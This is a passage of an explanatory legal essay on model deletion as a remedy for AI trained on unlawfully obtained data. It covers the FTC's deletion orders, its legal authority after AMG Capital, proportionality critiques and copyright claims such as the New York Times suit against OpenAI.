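# Objections to Model Deletion as Proposed by Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters

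## What did Hutson and Winters propose, and what have regulators ordered?

Model deletion is a legal remedy that requires a company to destroy an AI model trained on unlawfully obtained data. Lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement or algorithmic destruction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first ordered it in 2019 and had used it in at least nine more cases by January 2025. When Daniel Wilf-Townsend surveyed the practice in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025), no statute dealt specifically with the remedy and no court had ruled on it.

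Two American privacy lawyers, Jevan Hutson and Ben Winters, in *America's Next "Stop Model!"* (2024), argued in the Georgetown Law Technology Review that US enforcers should order model deletion more often and that legislatures should write it into law. Hutson has since turned to machine unlearning, a family of methods meant to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model without discarding the model. That is the subject of Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*

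### Why deleting the data is not enough

The remedy responds to how developers build models. Most of the models at issue are neural networks, which are layers of connected, simple computing units. Each connection has a number, called a weight or parameter, that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train the network, a developer runs examples through it, measures how far its output is from the right answer, and has software adjust the weights to reduce the error. The software repeats this many times. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a network trained on enough images of handwritten numbers can give its best guess at the number in a new image.

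After training, the developer can throw the images away. The weights hold whatever training extracted from the images, and they are what the developer paid for. Stanford's AI Index estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost around $78 million. Anyone who has the weights can largely reproduce the model's abilities without training it again. So when an agency orders a company to delete only the unlawful photographs, the company keeps the model it wanted them for and can even use it to help train the next one.

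In *Algorithmic Destruction* (2022), the law professor Tiffany Li called this leftover influence an "algorithmic shadow". Models sometimes store passages of training data word for word, and Google researchers extracted more than 10,000 such examples from ChatGPT. Usually, though, the influence is a general ability that the data helped to produce, such as matching faces or estimating who is likely to fall ill. That ability also works on people whose records were never in the training set, so it can harm them too.

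Removing the influence of training data from a model is hard. Brandon LaLonde, in *Explaining model disgorgement* (2023), compared it to recovering the butter from a finished cake. Hutson used a similar image on a University of Washington School of Law podcast in 2026, describing training data as "baked into billions of parameters".

### The argument for deletion

Hutson and Winters wrote that businesses causing "algorithmic harm" should face deletion, "effectively destruction", of significant portions of their AI work: datasets, algorithms, models and other materials affected by illegally acquired data. Their two opening examples were a company that misleads users about whether it trains facial recognition on their uploaded photos, and an app that collects minors' data without verifiable parental consent and trains nutrition models on it. Both resemble cases that the FTC had already settled,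 so Hutson and Winters were asking for more of an existing practice.

Their formula combines harm with unlawful data, but a model can do harm even if its developer obtained every record lawfully, or contain some unlawful data that made no difference to anyone. Wilf-Townsend, who quotes Hutson and Winters among the remedy's proponents, focuses most of his criticism on the second case.

Hutson and Winters listed the competing terms for the remedy and put "model deletion" in their title. Wilf-Townsend cites their list and explains why he uses the same term. Disgorgement is a traditional equitable remedy that makes a wrongdoer give up the gains caused by the wrong, and courts keep it in proportion to those gains. The FTC's deletion orders contain no such limit, so calling them "disgorgement" suggests an established legal basis that they may not have. "Algorithm" is also too broad, since a model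 is specifically the output of running a training algorithm on data. LaLonde uses "destruction" for scrapping the whole model and "disgorgement" for removing only the offending data and its effects, though he concedes that an order to remove the effects can amount in practice to an order to scrap the model.

The main argument for model deletion is deterrence. Hutson and Winters said it would "disincentivize wanton data extractionism", meaning collecting as much data as possible and worrying about permission later. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, had made a similar point in 2019, when the agency fined Google for collecting children's data on YouTube without parental consent. He objected in his dissent that the fine would not reverse the value the data had added to YouTube's predictive algorithm. Meredith Whittaker, a former FTC adviser, said more bluntly in CyberScoop's *The FTC's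 biggest AI enforcement tool* (2023) that "the data and the models are where the money is."

Wilf-Townsend points out that a large enough fine could, in principle, deter as well as deletion. But he concedes to proponents of deletion that nothing in existing law makes fines or damages likely to reach that level, and that a company that pays once and keeps a profitable model will probably go on using it.

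Hutson and Winters also expected the threat of deletion to improve "dataset accountability". Winters had explained the mechanism to CyberScoop in July 2023. A company needs data provenance, a record of where its training data came from and which models used it, to confine a deletion order to the affected models. Without that record, Winters said, the agency is unlikely to be "particularly charitable", and the company may have to delete an "overinclusive set of data and of algorithms". The risk of having to delete too much gives companies a reason to keep records, but it also troubles the remedy's critics.

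Hutson and Winters also argued that model deletion "levels the playing field for law enforcement". Companies know far more about their own systems than the agencies investigating them do. An agency that can order the deletion of every model built from the unlawful data does not have to calculate how much money the data added to each one. That saves effort, but it also removes the step of checking whether the data added anything.

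Hutson and Winters call for legislation, which would give model deletion a firmer legal basis than the general powers the FTC has relied on. Li went further and proposed a privacy right to deletion that individuals could invoke. The FTC raised the possibility of a rule in an August 2022 notice on commercial surveillance, but by 2025 no statute or regulation specific to model deletion existed.

Hutson and Winters gave about five pages to the drawbacks of model deletion. Wilf-Townsend ranked those pages, along with Li's discussion and Goland's in *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), as the most detailed in the earlier literature, but he still thought the costs had gone mostly unexplored.

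### The FTC's orders

The FTC's wording changed little from case to case. The dates below are those of the final or court-filed orders, some of which came months after the FTC announced the settlements.

| Order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete, besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, November 2019 | Harvested Facebook users' data after saying it collected nothing identifiable | Anything the company had made even partly from the data, "including any algorithms or equations" |
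| Everalbum, May 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | "Any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" the data |
| Kurbo and WW International, March 2022 | Gathered children's data unlawfully through a weight-loss app | Nearly the same wording as Everalbum |
| Ring, June 2023 | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Any model or algorithm that Ring built even partly by reviewing and annotating the recordings, unless deletion was "technically infeasible" |
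| Edmodo, June 2023 | Broke the children's privacy law while providing educational technology | Nearly the same wording as Everalbum |
| Rite Aid, February 2024 | Ran a biased face recognition system that misidentified customers as criminals | "Any data, models, or algorithms derived in whole or in part" from the images |
| Avast, June 2024 | Sold browsing data after saying its products would block tracking | "Any models, algorithms, or software" based on the data |

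Several of these orders use the term "affected work product" for the models and algorithms that must be deleted. The term covers anything built "in whole or in part" with the unlawful data, so it includes a model even if that data contributed very little. Orders against X-Mode in April 2024 and against Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics in January 2025 use similar language.

The commissioners who supported the remedy argued that it keeps companies from profiting from their violations. Chopra wrote that the Everalbum order made the company "forfeit the fruits of its deception", and he called it an "important course correction" after the 2019 settlements with Google and Facebook, which had let both companies keep their algorithms. Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter based the agency's authority on its power to order relief "reasonably tailored to the violation of the law", and summed up the message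 to companies tempted to train on illicit data as "Not worth it." The World Privacy Forum noted that the Everalbum order also required the deletion of "face embeddings", numerical descriptions of faces that were derived from users' photos and that software can compare.

That explanation fits Rite Aid less well, because the central complaint was about how the pharmacy chain used face recognition in its stores. The law firm Mintz (2024) says the case was the FTC's first use of its unfairness authority against an allegedly discriminatory use of AI. Deleting the models took a harmful tool out of service, whether or not Rite Aid had profited from it. Of all the orders, this one comes closest to addressing the broad "algorithmic harm" that Hutson and Winters had in mind.

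The Ring order makes an exception for cases where deletion is technically infeasible. The quoted terms of the other orders contain no such exception.

The July 2023 order over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant did not require model deletion, though some accounts of the remedy include it. The FTC alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings to train its speech recognition and had deceived parents about deleting them. Under the order, once Amazon deleted recordings as the law required, it could not use them for "the creation or improvement" of its models, but it did not have to destroy any model already trained on them. Wilf-Townsend treats this as a limit on future training and leaves it out of his list of deletion orders. The distinction is sound, because Amazon kept the benefit that model deletion is supposed to remove.

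By mid-2023, Ben Wiseman, a senior FTC privacy official, had told CyberScoop that model deletion was a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy. In 2026, Hutson said the FTC had used it "upwards of nine times". Most of those uses are consent orders, which are binding settlements whose terms no court has tested in a contested case. They show what the FTC was willing to ask for and what companies were willing to sign, but they are much weaker evidence of what a judge would impose on a company that fought back.

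### The FTC since 2025

The FTC under Chair Andrew Ferguson has shown little interest in the remedy. Its settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas, announced on March 30, 2026, seemed a natural case for it. According to the complaint, OkCupid had shared user data with an unrelated company without consent and had taken extensive steps since 2014 to conceal it. The settlement forbids the companies to misrepresent their data practices, but Hughes and Whitford (2026) report in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that it requires no payment or deletion. They add that the agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had no deletion terms either.

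On the day of the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Meador was speaking for himself. Duball (2026), in *IAPP Global Summit 2026*, places his remarks within a broader preference for case-by-case enforcement over general rules.

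The FTC still requires companies to delete data. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a September 2025 settlement with the company Apitor requires it to delete children's information on request. Another law firm, Alston & Bird, describes an order first proposed in December 2025 that gives an educational technology provider 90 days to complete a required deletion. In describing the deletion terms, both firms mention information about people but not the models a company might have built from it. Model deletion therefore looks dormant, though the agency has not renounced it.

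The OkCupid case did apparently lead to the deletion of some models, though no order required it. The photos had gone to Clarifai, a facial recognition company, which told the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company also deleted the models it had trained on them. Clarifai gave that assurance to the office of Representative Lori Trahan on April 16, according to PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026). OkCupid had broken its promise to users, but the models belonged to Clarifai, which was not a party to the case and which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing. This makes the settlement harder to read as a test of the agency's attitude toward model deletion.

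Litigants other than the FTC have also sought model deletion. Texas sought it from Meta under the state's biometric privacy law. The New York Times has asked a federal court to order the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models and any others that incorporate its articles, under a Copyright Act provision that lets courts order the destruction of items used to make unlawful copies. Claims like these could lead a court to consider model deletion even if the FTC never orders it again.

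One objection is that the FTC may no longer have the authority to obtain model deletion orders after AMG Capital, a 2021 Supreme Court decision that narrowed its remedies in federal court. Wilf-Townsend and Christina Lee, whose critiques Jotwell reviewed together, question how well the remedy fits the wrong. Wilf-Townsend objects that a "no bad bytes" rule requires deleting a model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful. Deletion can also hurt people and firms that rely on the model or build on it but have done nothing unlawful. A company may be unable to identify which models used the data, and a regulator may be unable to check that every copy is gone. Machine unlearning, the subject of Hutson's later work, might let an agency get much of what it wants without destroying the model.

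## Can the FTC order model deletion after AMG Capital?

AMG Capital stopped the FTC from using one section of the FTC Act to take money from companies. A model deletion order takes no money, so the decision probably does not bar one. But FTC officials have defended model deletion by comparing it to the kind of relief the Supreme Court ruled out. The agency's other legal routes also have their own conditions.

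*AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* concerned Scott Tucker, whose companies made payday loans. The FTC accused them of deceptive lending and sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the agency ask a federal court for an injunction without first going through its own administrative process. Relying on that section, the district court barred Tucker from future violations and ordered him to pay $1.27 billion in restitution and disgorgement. The Ninth Circuit upheld the award, but the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2021, holding that Section 13(b) does not authorize "equitable monetary relief".

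Justice Stephen Breyer's opinion relied on the text and structure of the Act. Section 13(b) refers to a "permanent injunction" and does not mention money. In a passage quoted by SCOTUSblog, Breyer wrote that the provision as a whole "focuses upon relief that is prospective, not retrospective". Section 19, which Congress enacted two years later, lets courts award money, but only under certain conditions. The justices did not believe that Congress would have written those conditions if the FTC could already get the same money without meeting them. When the FTC argued that its other powers were too weak to compensate consumers, the Court said it should raise the problem with Congress.

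The difficulty for model deletion begins with its description as "disgorgement". In a speech in February 2021, ten weeks before AMG Capital, the FTC's acting chair, Rebecca Slaughter, explained the Everalbum order as an extension of ordinary practice. She said the FTC "routinely" made companies disgorge money earned through deceptive marketing and should likewise make them give up algorithms built from unlawful data. Hutson and Winters quoted the speech in a very early draft of their article, presented at a conference in September 2022, and called monetary disgorgement model deletion's "analogue".

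If the analogy is right, a company could argue that the FTC cannot use Section 13(b) to destroy an asset whose value it could not collect under that section. Renaming the remedy would not fully answer this argument, because taking away past gains is a retrospective aim whether the gains are dollars or software. Chopra praised the Everalbum order for taking away such gains.

### Is deletion prospective?

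Wilf-Townsend replies that a deletion order, whatever it is called, is non-monetary and prevents the company from using the model in the future. The Court said that Section 13(b) authorizes forward-looking, non-monetary injunctions, so he concludes that model deletion "should be unaffected" by AMG.

Wilf-Townsend's argument about the money is well supported. Whether deletion is prospective depends more on why the FTC wants the model deleted. Christina Lee, in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2026), observes that regulators first used the remedy against companies that had collected data unlawfully and later extended it to AI whose use causes harm. Wilf-Townsend's argument works well for harmful use, as in the Rite Aid case, but it is weaker if the only wrong was in how the company got the data. The company can then say that the deception is over and the model hurts nobody, which makes deletion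 look like a penalty for past conduct. In response, the FTC would need to identify some continuing harm, such as the model's ability to reveal personal information from its training data.

The FTC would therefore do better in court to talk about what a model will do if it isn't deleted than about the "fruits" of a deception. Wilf-Townsend notes that the agency itself has begun to use the phrase "model deletion", and cites the FTC's February 2024 announcement of the Avast settlement.

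Hutson and Winters seem to have changed their minds about AMG. In the 2022 draft they wrote that the decision left the FTC without authority to seek the remedy under Section 13(b). But a few pages later they stressed that the remedy "is not monetary", which is the main reason to think the FTC kept that authority. They had warned readers that they would revise the draft substantially. Wilf-Townsend cites two pages of their published article to support his view that AMG does not affect model deletion.

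In the draft, Hutson and Winters wanted lawmakers to write the remedy into statute to "insulate it from potential challenge". They acknowledged by this that a company could challenge the FTC's authority, but not that the company would win, since they also argued that existing consumer protection laws implicitly support the remedy.

### The FTC's legal routes

The FTC can still seek injunctions under Section 13(b) after AMG. In July 2021, a federal court rejected a company's attempt to end an FTC case by citing the decision, ruling that AMG did not preclude claims for permanent injunctions, according to *Post-AMG Scorecard (Updated)*, a tally of such cases by the law firm Kelley Drye. To get an injunction, the FTC has to prove a violation and persuade the judge that the balance of interests and the public interest favor the order. Unlike a private plaintiff, it does not have to show irreparable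 injury. Wilf-Townsend describes the test as essentially a policy inquiry, so a court could order deletion but would not have to.

Timing may be a bigger obstacle than AMG. In *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019), the Third Circuit, a regional federal appeals court, held that the FTC can use Section 13(b) only against ongoing or imminent violations. Under that reading, if a company deceived its users, trained a model on their photos, and then corrected its privacy policy, the FTC might have no case under Section 13(b) unless it could show that continuing to use the model is itself unfair or deceptive, or that the company was about to break the law again.

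The FTC can avoid Section 13(b) by bringing an administrative case under Section 5, which prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. The agency files a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and issues a cease-and-desist order if there was a violation. The company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FTC's factual findings if the evidence supports them. AMG does not restrict this process, and six of the ten deletion orders that Wilf-Townsend lists were administrative orders, including those against Everalbum and Avast. The other four, against Kurbo, Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid, were court orders that the companies had agreed to.

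A cease-and-desist order can require deletion if the FTC can treat use of the model as part of the unlawful practice. The drawback is that the order normally becomes final only after the company has lost its appeals or missed the deadline to appeal, and by then the company may have replaced the model with a newer one.

If a company violates a final FTC order, Section 5(l) allows civil penalties and lets a court grant "mandatory injunctions and such other and further equitable relief" as it considers appropriate to enforce the order. A mandatory injunction commands someone to do something, so deletion fits these words better than any others in the Act. But the FTC can use Section 5(l) only against a company already under an order. It had such an order against Facebook in 2019 but did not use it to seek deletion.

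Section 19 allows "such relief as the court finds necessary to redress injury to consumers". The FTC can use it without an earlier order if a company has broken one of the agency's rules. Otherwise, the agency needs a final cease-and-desist order and must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Deletion fits poorly in both cases because destroying a model does not compensate anyone. The FTC would have to argue that the model's existence continues to injure the people whose data trained it. That argument is plausible for a model that can recognize their faces, but much less so for one that learned a little about English grammar from their messages.

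Children's privacy cases avoid some of these difficulties. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the FTC's rule under it require online services to get verifiable parental consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC has to show that the service was covered and collected the data without proper consent, rather than prove the vaguer charge of unfairness or deception. A rule violation also lets the agency seek civil penalties and relief under Section 19. Kurbo and Edmodo agreed to delete models in COPPA cases that ended in court-approved injunctions and civil penalties. Hutson and Winters argued in their draft that the FTC won such a strong settlement from Kurbo partly because the COPPA violations were clear, and pointed out that American adults have no equivalent law.

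The FTC can obtain a consent order without proving its case. A company may sign one to avoid the cost and publicity of litigation, or because the model is no longer worth much to it. Wilf-Townsend, citing earlier work by the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, notes that the FTC handles privacy cases almost entirely through settlements. As a result, it has never had to name a specific legal source for model deletion.

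Cambridge Analytica is a partial exception. The FTC announced its order against the company as an "opinion and order", although Wilf-Townsend labels it a consent order. The commissioners ruled on the case, but nobody argued the other side because the company, which had gone bankrupt, did not answer the complaint.

AMG may even have made deletion more attractive to the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) describes Section 13(b) as the agency's main way of getting money from first-time violators before the ruling. Without that option, the FTC has more reason to seek a remedy other than money for a first offense.

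### Must the FTC consider a milder order?

Even if the FTC has the power to order deletion, it may have to consider a less drastic remedy first. The precedent is *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission*, which concerned overcoats sold under the trade name "Alpacuna". According to LexPlug's summary of the case, the coats were a blend of alpaca, mohair, wool and cotton, and contained no vicuña, a rare and expensive fleece. The FTC found the name deceptive and ordered the company to stop using it, apparently without considering whether qualifying words next to the name would have been enough.

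In *Jacob Siegel Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court left the FTC wide discretion over remedies, but required it to consider whether a milder order would protect the public adequately before eliminating a valuable trade name. The Court sent the case back for the agency to do so.

This could help a company fight a deletion order. A model, like a trade name, can be a valuable asset, and an order covering everything built "in whole or in part" from the data shows no sign that anyone considered retraining the model or restricting its use. The company could also argue that removing a misleading name stops it from deceiving new customers, whereas a model trained on deceptively collected photos does not deceive anyone new merely by existing. The FTC would then have to explain what deleting the model protects the public from.

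The precedent only requires the FTC to consider alternatives, however, so a court might accept a well-reasoned explanation of why they would fail. In an earlier case, *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an order to remove the word "White" from the name of a lumber product. It reasoned that clinging to a benefit gained by misrepresentation is a kind of fraud, even if the misrepresentation was innocent. That reasoning is close to the moral argument for model deletion, and it would help the FTC against a company that had misled its users by accident. Neither precedent helps a company that has already agreed in a settlement to delete its models.

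### Copyright law and the states

Unlike the FTC Act, copyright law expressly authorizes courts to order destruction. Under 17 U.S.C. 503(b), they may order it for infringing copies and for the "articles by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. The statute's examples include plates, molds and film negatives. Wilf-Townsend thinks the provision plausibly covers an AI model if users can get it to generate copyrighted material.

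This is narrower than the FTC's usual wording. A copyright owner relying on that phrase would have to show that the model can reproduce protected work, whereas the FTC's orders cover any model that unlawful data helped to build. Courts also don't have to order destruction. Before doing so, they ask whether the owner has suffered irreparable injury, whether money would be inadequate compensation, which side would suffer more from the decision, and what the public interest requires. Still, by February 2024, four of 16 copyright complaints over generative AI had explicitly sought the destruction of models, according to a count by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson that Wilf-Townsend quotes.

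In AMG, the Supreme Court interpreted a federal statute, so the decision does not bind state attorneys general who sue under their own state's consumer protection or privacy law. The remedies they can obtain depend on that law. Hutson and Winters wrote in 2022 that model deletion was "arguably" available to attorneys general, though none had yet used it. Texas asked for model deletion in its biometric privacy case against Meta, but Meta settled for $1.4 billion in July 2024 before a court could decide whether Texas law allowed it.

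Wilf-Townsend expects judges to apply the same four-part test to model deletion under other statutes because it is the default test for permanent injunctions. If he is right, a company contesting deletion will usually be able to ask the judge to weigh its own losses and the public's.

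## Is deletion proportionate, and who else does it hurt?

Deletion is roughly proportionate when the unlawful data gave a model most of its value, and far out of proportion when that data was a trivial part of a huge training set. The FTC's usual wording treats the two cases alike. This is the main objection of Wilf-Townsend, who accepts much of the deterrence argument and wants to limit the remedy rather than abolish it.

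Under the "no bad bytes" rule, a company can lose a model even if the unlawful data is unrelated to the model's purpose and the company did not know about the violation. The rule does not require weighing the model's value against the harm. Wilf-Townsend writes that, by this logic, OpenAI could lose its language models over one unlawfully used 500-word blog post.

He illustrates the scale with Shakespeare's complete works, which come to about 1.18 million tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, so the works would make up about 0.000009% of the total. If training on them had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require deleting the whole model, including its ability to write software and translate, which it would have learned almost as well without Shakespeare.

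Wilf-Townsend grants that deletion was plausibly proportionate in the FTC's cases so far. Cambridge Analytica had gathered data on tens of millions of Facebook users, apparently to build the targeting tools it had to delete. Everalbum had combined its users' photos with public datasets, but competitors could get the public data too, so the photos probably supplied much of the commercial value. He has to infer this because the FTC's complaints contain little detail about how the companies trained their models. But he worries about the same rule being used against very large models, especially by private litigants, who have less reason than a public agency to hold back.

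### What disgorgement would take

Traditional disgorgement measures what the wrongdoer gained rather than what the victim lost. These amounts are often similar, as when someone steals a car, but a company may earn more from a person's data than that person could. Disgorgement lets a court take the larger amount. The court still has to connect the gain to the wrong. Wilf-Townsend quotes the usual measure, "the net profit attributable to the underlying wrong", and notes that the claimant must normally supply enough evidence for a reasonable estimate.

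The U.S. Supreme Court enforced similar limits in *Liu v. SEC* (2020). Charles Liu and Xin Wang had raised nearly $27 million from foreign investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused them of overspending on marketing and salaries and diverting some of the money. According to an American Law Institute summary, the lower courts ordered them to give up everything they had raised, minus what was left in the project's accounts. The Supreme Court vacated that judgment 8–1. It approved disgorgement that "does not exceed a wrongdoer's net profits and is awarded for victims" (SCOTUSblog, *Liu v. Securities and Exchange Commission*). Justice Sonia Sotomayor added that "courts must deduct legitimate expenses" first (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, 2020).

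For an AI model, those expenses could include computing power, engineers' wages and lawfully acquired data. A deletion order deducts none of them, destroys what they paid for, and gives the victims no money. *Liu* interpreted a securities statute, so it does not directly control FTC injunctions. But the comparison is relevant when officials defend deletion as a way to take back unlawful gains.

More recently, in *Sripetch v. SEC* (June 2026), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the SEC can obtain disgorgement without proving that investors lost money. This helps privacy claimants somewhat, because they often have trouble proving a financial loss. Yet the Court still referred to "the value of the gain attributable to" the defendant's wrong, as reported by Cadigan, Shah and Skey (2026) in *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement*.

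In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee finds a closer parallel in criminal procedure. American courts exclude evidence from an illegal search, along with further evidence that the search led police to find. So the law does sometimes take away a gain without giving it to the victim, as model deletion does. But prosecutors can still use evidence that the police would have found anyway. A similar exception for AI would protect a company that could show it would have built much the same model from lawful data. The FTC's standard wording has no such exception.

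### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative. A company has a model worth $100 million, trained on 10 billion documents, of which 10 million, or 0.1%, are unlawful. If every document contributed equally, $100,000 of the model's value would come from the unlawful ones. Deletion would destroy 1,000 times that amount. Different facts produce very different ratios:

| Illustrative facts | Value from the unlawful data | Value destroyed, as a multiple |
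|---|---|---|
| 0.1% unlawful, value spread evenly | $100,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% unlawful, value spread evenly | $95 million | about 1.05 |
| 0.1% unlawful, but the source of 60% of the value | $60 million | about 1.7 |

The last row might describe a model sold to read medical scans, if the company trained it on scans it had obtained unlawfully and on ordinary web pages. Counting documents would badly understate the value of those scans.

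The table also leaves out harm. If the 10 million documents were patients' records and the model could repeat them, the $100,000 in the first row would not measure the harm to the patients.

### Deterrence and settlement pressure

Proponents can reply that a remedy limited to $100,000 would deter nobody from building a $100 million model. Wilf-Townsend cites Hutson and Winters on this point for their defense of "strict and punitive enforcement". Jeremy Straub, a computer scientist who opposes deletion, writes in *Algorithmic Disgorgement is Bad for Science and Society* (2023) that a company may be willing to pay even the FTC's largest fines if the algorithm is valuable enough.

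Wilf-Townsend agrees that penalties sometimes need to exceed the gain, because enforcers do not catch every violator. If the FTC caught one violator in ten, a $1 million penalty would cancel the expected profit in the first row of the table. Destroying the $100 million model would make sense only if the FTC caught one in a thousand. Proponents might say that unlawful training data is that hard to detect, since the companies hold the records. Even so, the penalty should depend on the odds of detection, but the cost of deletion depends on the model's value.

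He also warns that a penalty this large could discourage companies from building useful models. Neither he nor Straub measures this effect, so its size is unknown.

The threat of deletion can also distort settlements. In the first row of the table, a 1% chance of losing the model is an expected loss of $1 million, ten times the value of the unlawful data. A claimant with a very small grievance could therefore demand a large payment. Wilf-Townsend compares this to a tax on the developer's continued existence. Developers would face less pressure to settle if judges weighed the hardship to each side before ordering deletion, as they do in copyright cases, and the most pressure if judges adopted the FTC's wording.

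Private litigants can bargain over a deletion order after winning it. If the model is worth more to the company than its destruction is worth to the claimant, the company can pay to keep it. Wilf-Townsend thinks this is fair when the claimant's data supplied most of the value. The FTC cannot easily sell a company permission to keep benefiting from a violation, so its orders are more likely to destroy something useful.

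### Wilf-Townsend's test

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a court first roughly estimate the model's value and how much of it came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is probably appropriate. Otherwise, the court should consider the company's culpability, the hardship to each side and the alternatives.

Deliberate or repeated violations could justify deletion even when it costs the company far more than it gained. His examples include Amazon, which, according to the FTC, discovered several times that it was failing to delete Alexa users' location data and did not fix the problem. A developer is far less culpable if it bought a dataset in good faith from a supplier who misdescribed it.

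He weighs the hardships by analogy to cases about buildings that extend slightly onto a neighbor's land. Courts usually let the building stand and make its owner pay if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder did not know the building crossed the boundary. Similarly, an innocent developer could keep a model that contains a little unlawful data, would be expensive to retrain and does the claimant little harm. But the balance changes if the model keeps exposing someone's private information and only deletion will stop it. Courts also start by favoring removal of the building, so the developer would have to show that the hardships are seriously unequal.

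The alternatives to deletion include filters on the model's output, additional training and a compulsory license, under which the company pays each time the model produces something close enough to a protected work. A court would have to decide what counts as close enough, and filters sometimes fail. Wilf-Townsend accepts that deletion may occasionally be the better choice because it is easier to administer.

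Law professor Margot Kaminski, who reviewed both articles for Jotwell, objects to the first step. A test based on value brings back the calculation that deletion lets an agency skip, and she writes that it "could undo some of the central benefits" of the remedy.

Wilf-Townsend answers that a rough estimate will often do. Nobody needs to know exactly what GPT-4 is worth to see that John Irving's novel *The Cider House Rules* accounts for very little of its value. Rough estimates work for giant general models and small specialized ones, but Kaminski's objection is much stronger for models in between. Suppose a company takes a lawful general model and trains it further on unlawful hospital records. The product would be useless to hospitals if either the records or the general model were missing. A court could presume that the records supplied most of the value unless the company proved otherwise,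 which would spare the agency some of the work. Training-data attribution, which tries to estimate how much particular data influenced a model, might also help. Frazier and Lee (2026) discussed it in *Scaling Laws* alongside other alternatives to deletion.

### Deletion as a product recall

Lee argues that "algorithmic disgorgement" names two different remedies. One destroys a model because of how a company got the training data, and the other because the model's use causes harm, even if all the data was lawful. She compares the second to a product recall and cites Hutson and Winters among its advocates.

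A recall depends on whether the product is dangerous in normal or foreseeable use and whether a smaller fix would make it safe, not on the share of unlawful data. Lee's example is Amazon's résumé-screening tool, which marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon edited the tool to ignore such terms, but could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, and abandoned it. Deletion suits a tool like this, which has one purpose and cannot serve it safely.

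Most recalls are milder than model deletion, which skips the usual intermediate stages. As Kaminski explains in a review, regulators can begin with warning labels or minor repairs and go on to halt production and require refunds.

Lee thinks the Rite Aid order combined the two remedies badly. The case was about use, but the deletion clause covered models derived from the images. Those models did not necessarily include the one in Rite Aid's system, which came from outside vendors. The order's five-year ban on facial recognition was a surer way to take the tool out of service. Deleting a model also would not stop employees from profiling customers. In one incident, Rite Aid called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to an image described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

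A single lawsuit can seek deletion both because of where a model's training data came from and because of what the model does to its users. A mother who sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, after her son's suicide alleged that the company had unlawfully used his data for training and that the chatbot itself was dangerous.

### Who loses when a base model is deleted?

Lee's other objection is that many companies may depend on the same model. Suppose a data broker tricks people into handing over photos and sells the photos to a developer, which uses them in good faith to train a base model, a general model that other firms adapt. One firm adapts it to sort medical scans, and another to spot empty supermarket shelves. Both use the model through the developer's cloud service.

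If a regulator makes the developer delete the base model, both services stop working until the firms find and adapt a replacement. This also affects hospitals and supermarkets that had never heard of the broker. The developer loses what it spent on training, though a rich one can start again. The broker has already been paid and keeps the money unless another part of the order takes it away. The OkCupid case ended similarly, with Clarifai rather than OkCupid losing its models.

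Had the developer itself tricked people into giving up their photos, deletion would punish the right company. The other firms would still suffer.

One reply is that a company should not become immune to deletion by growing large. If the number of people relying on a model counts against deleting it, a company has a reason to sign up customers before regulators act. Adding lawful data also reduces the unlawful share without helping anyone whose data the company took. Wilf-Townsend's test has both problems because it considers third parties and the share of value. His culpability factor is a partial safeguard, since it allows a court to order deletion against a deliberate violator even when those factors weigh against it. A court could also protect customers by giving them time to switch before the deletion takes effect.

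### The New York Times and OpenAI

The largest test of these arguments may be the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI. It demands the destruction of OpenAI's models, in terms broad enough to include those released after the suit began in December 2023. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Authors Alliance, November 2026).

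Wilf-Townsend's view of the case seems to have softened. The abstract of an early version, *Ordering Model Deletion* (2024), named it as a case where deletion was likely to be "disproportionate and contrary to law". The 2025 article says that deletion might be justified if OpenAI's models violated copyright in huge portions of their training data.

The difference matters because the Times's articles alone are probably a small share of that data, even if they are unusually well written and accurate. The work of all the authors and publishers suing OpenAI would be a larger share. Wilf-Townsend recognizes that many small interests can add up to a serious one, and recommends group litigation as the best way for a court to consider them together. But the court would also have to consider the models' users, and whether filters or license fees would protect the publishers well enough.

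### Publishing the model instead

Straub's essay predates Hutson and Winters's article and criticizes deletion in general. He argues that deletion punishes society by throwing away useful technology after the public has suffered the harm done in creating it. By comparison, he notes, the SEC does not burn the unlawful profits it collects.

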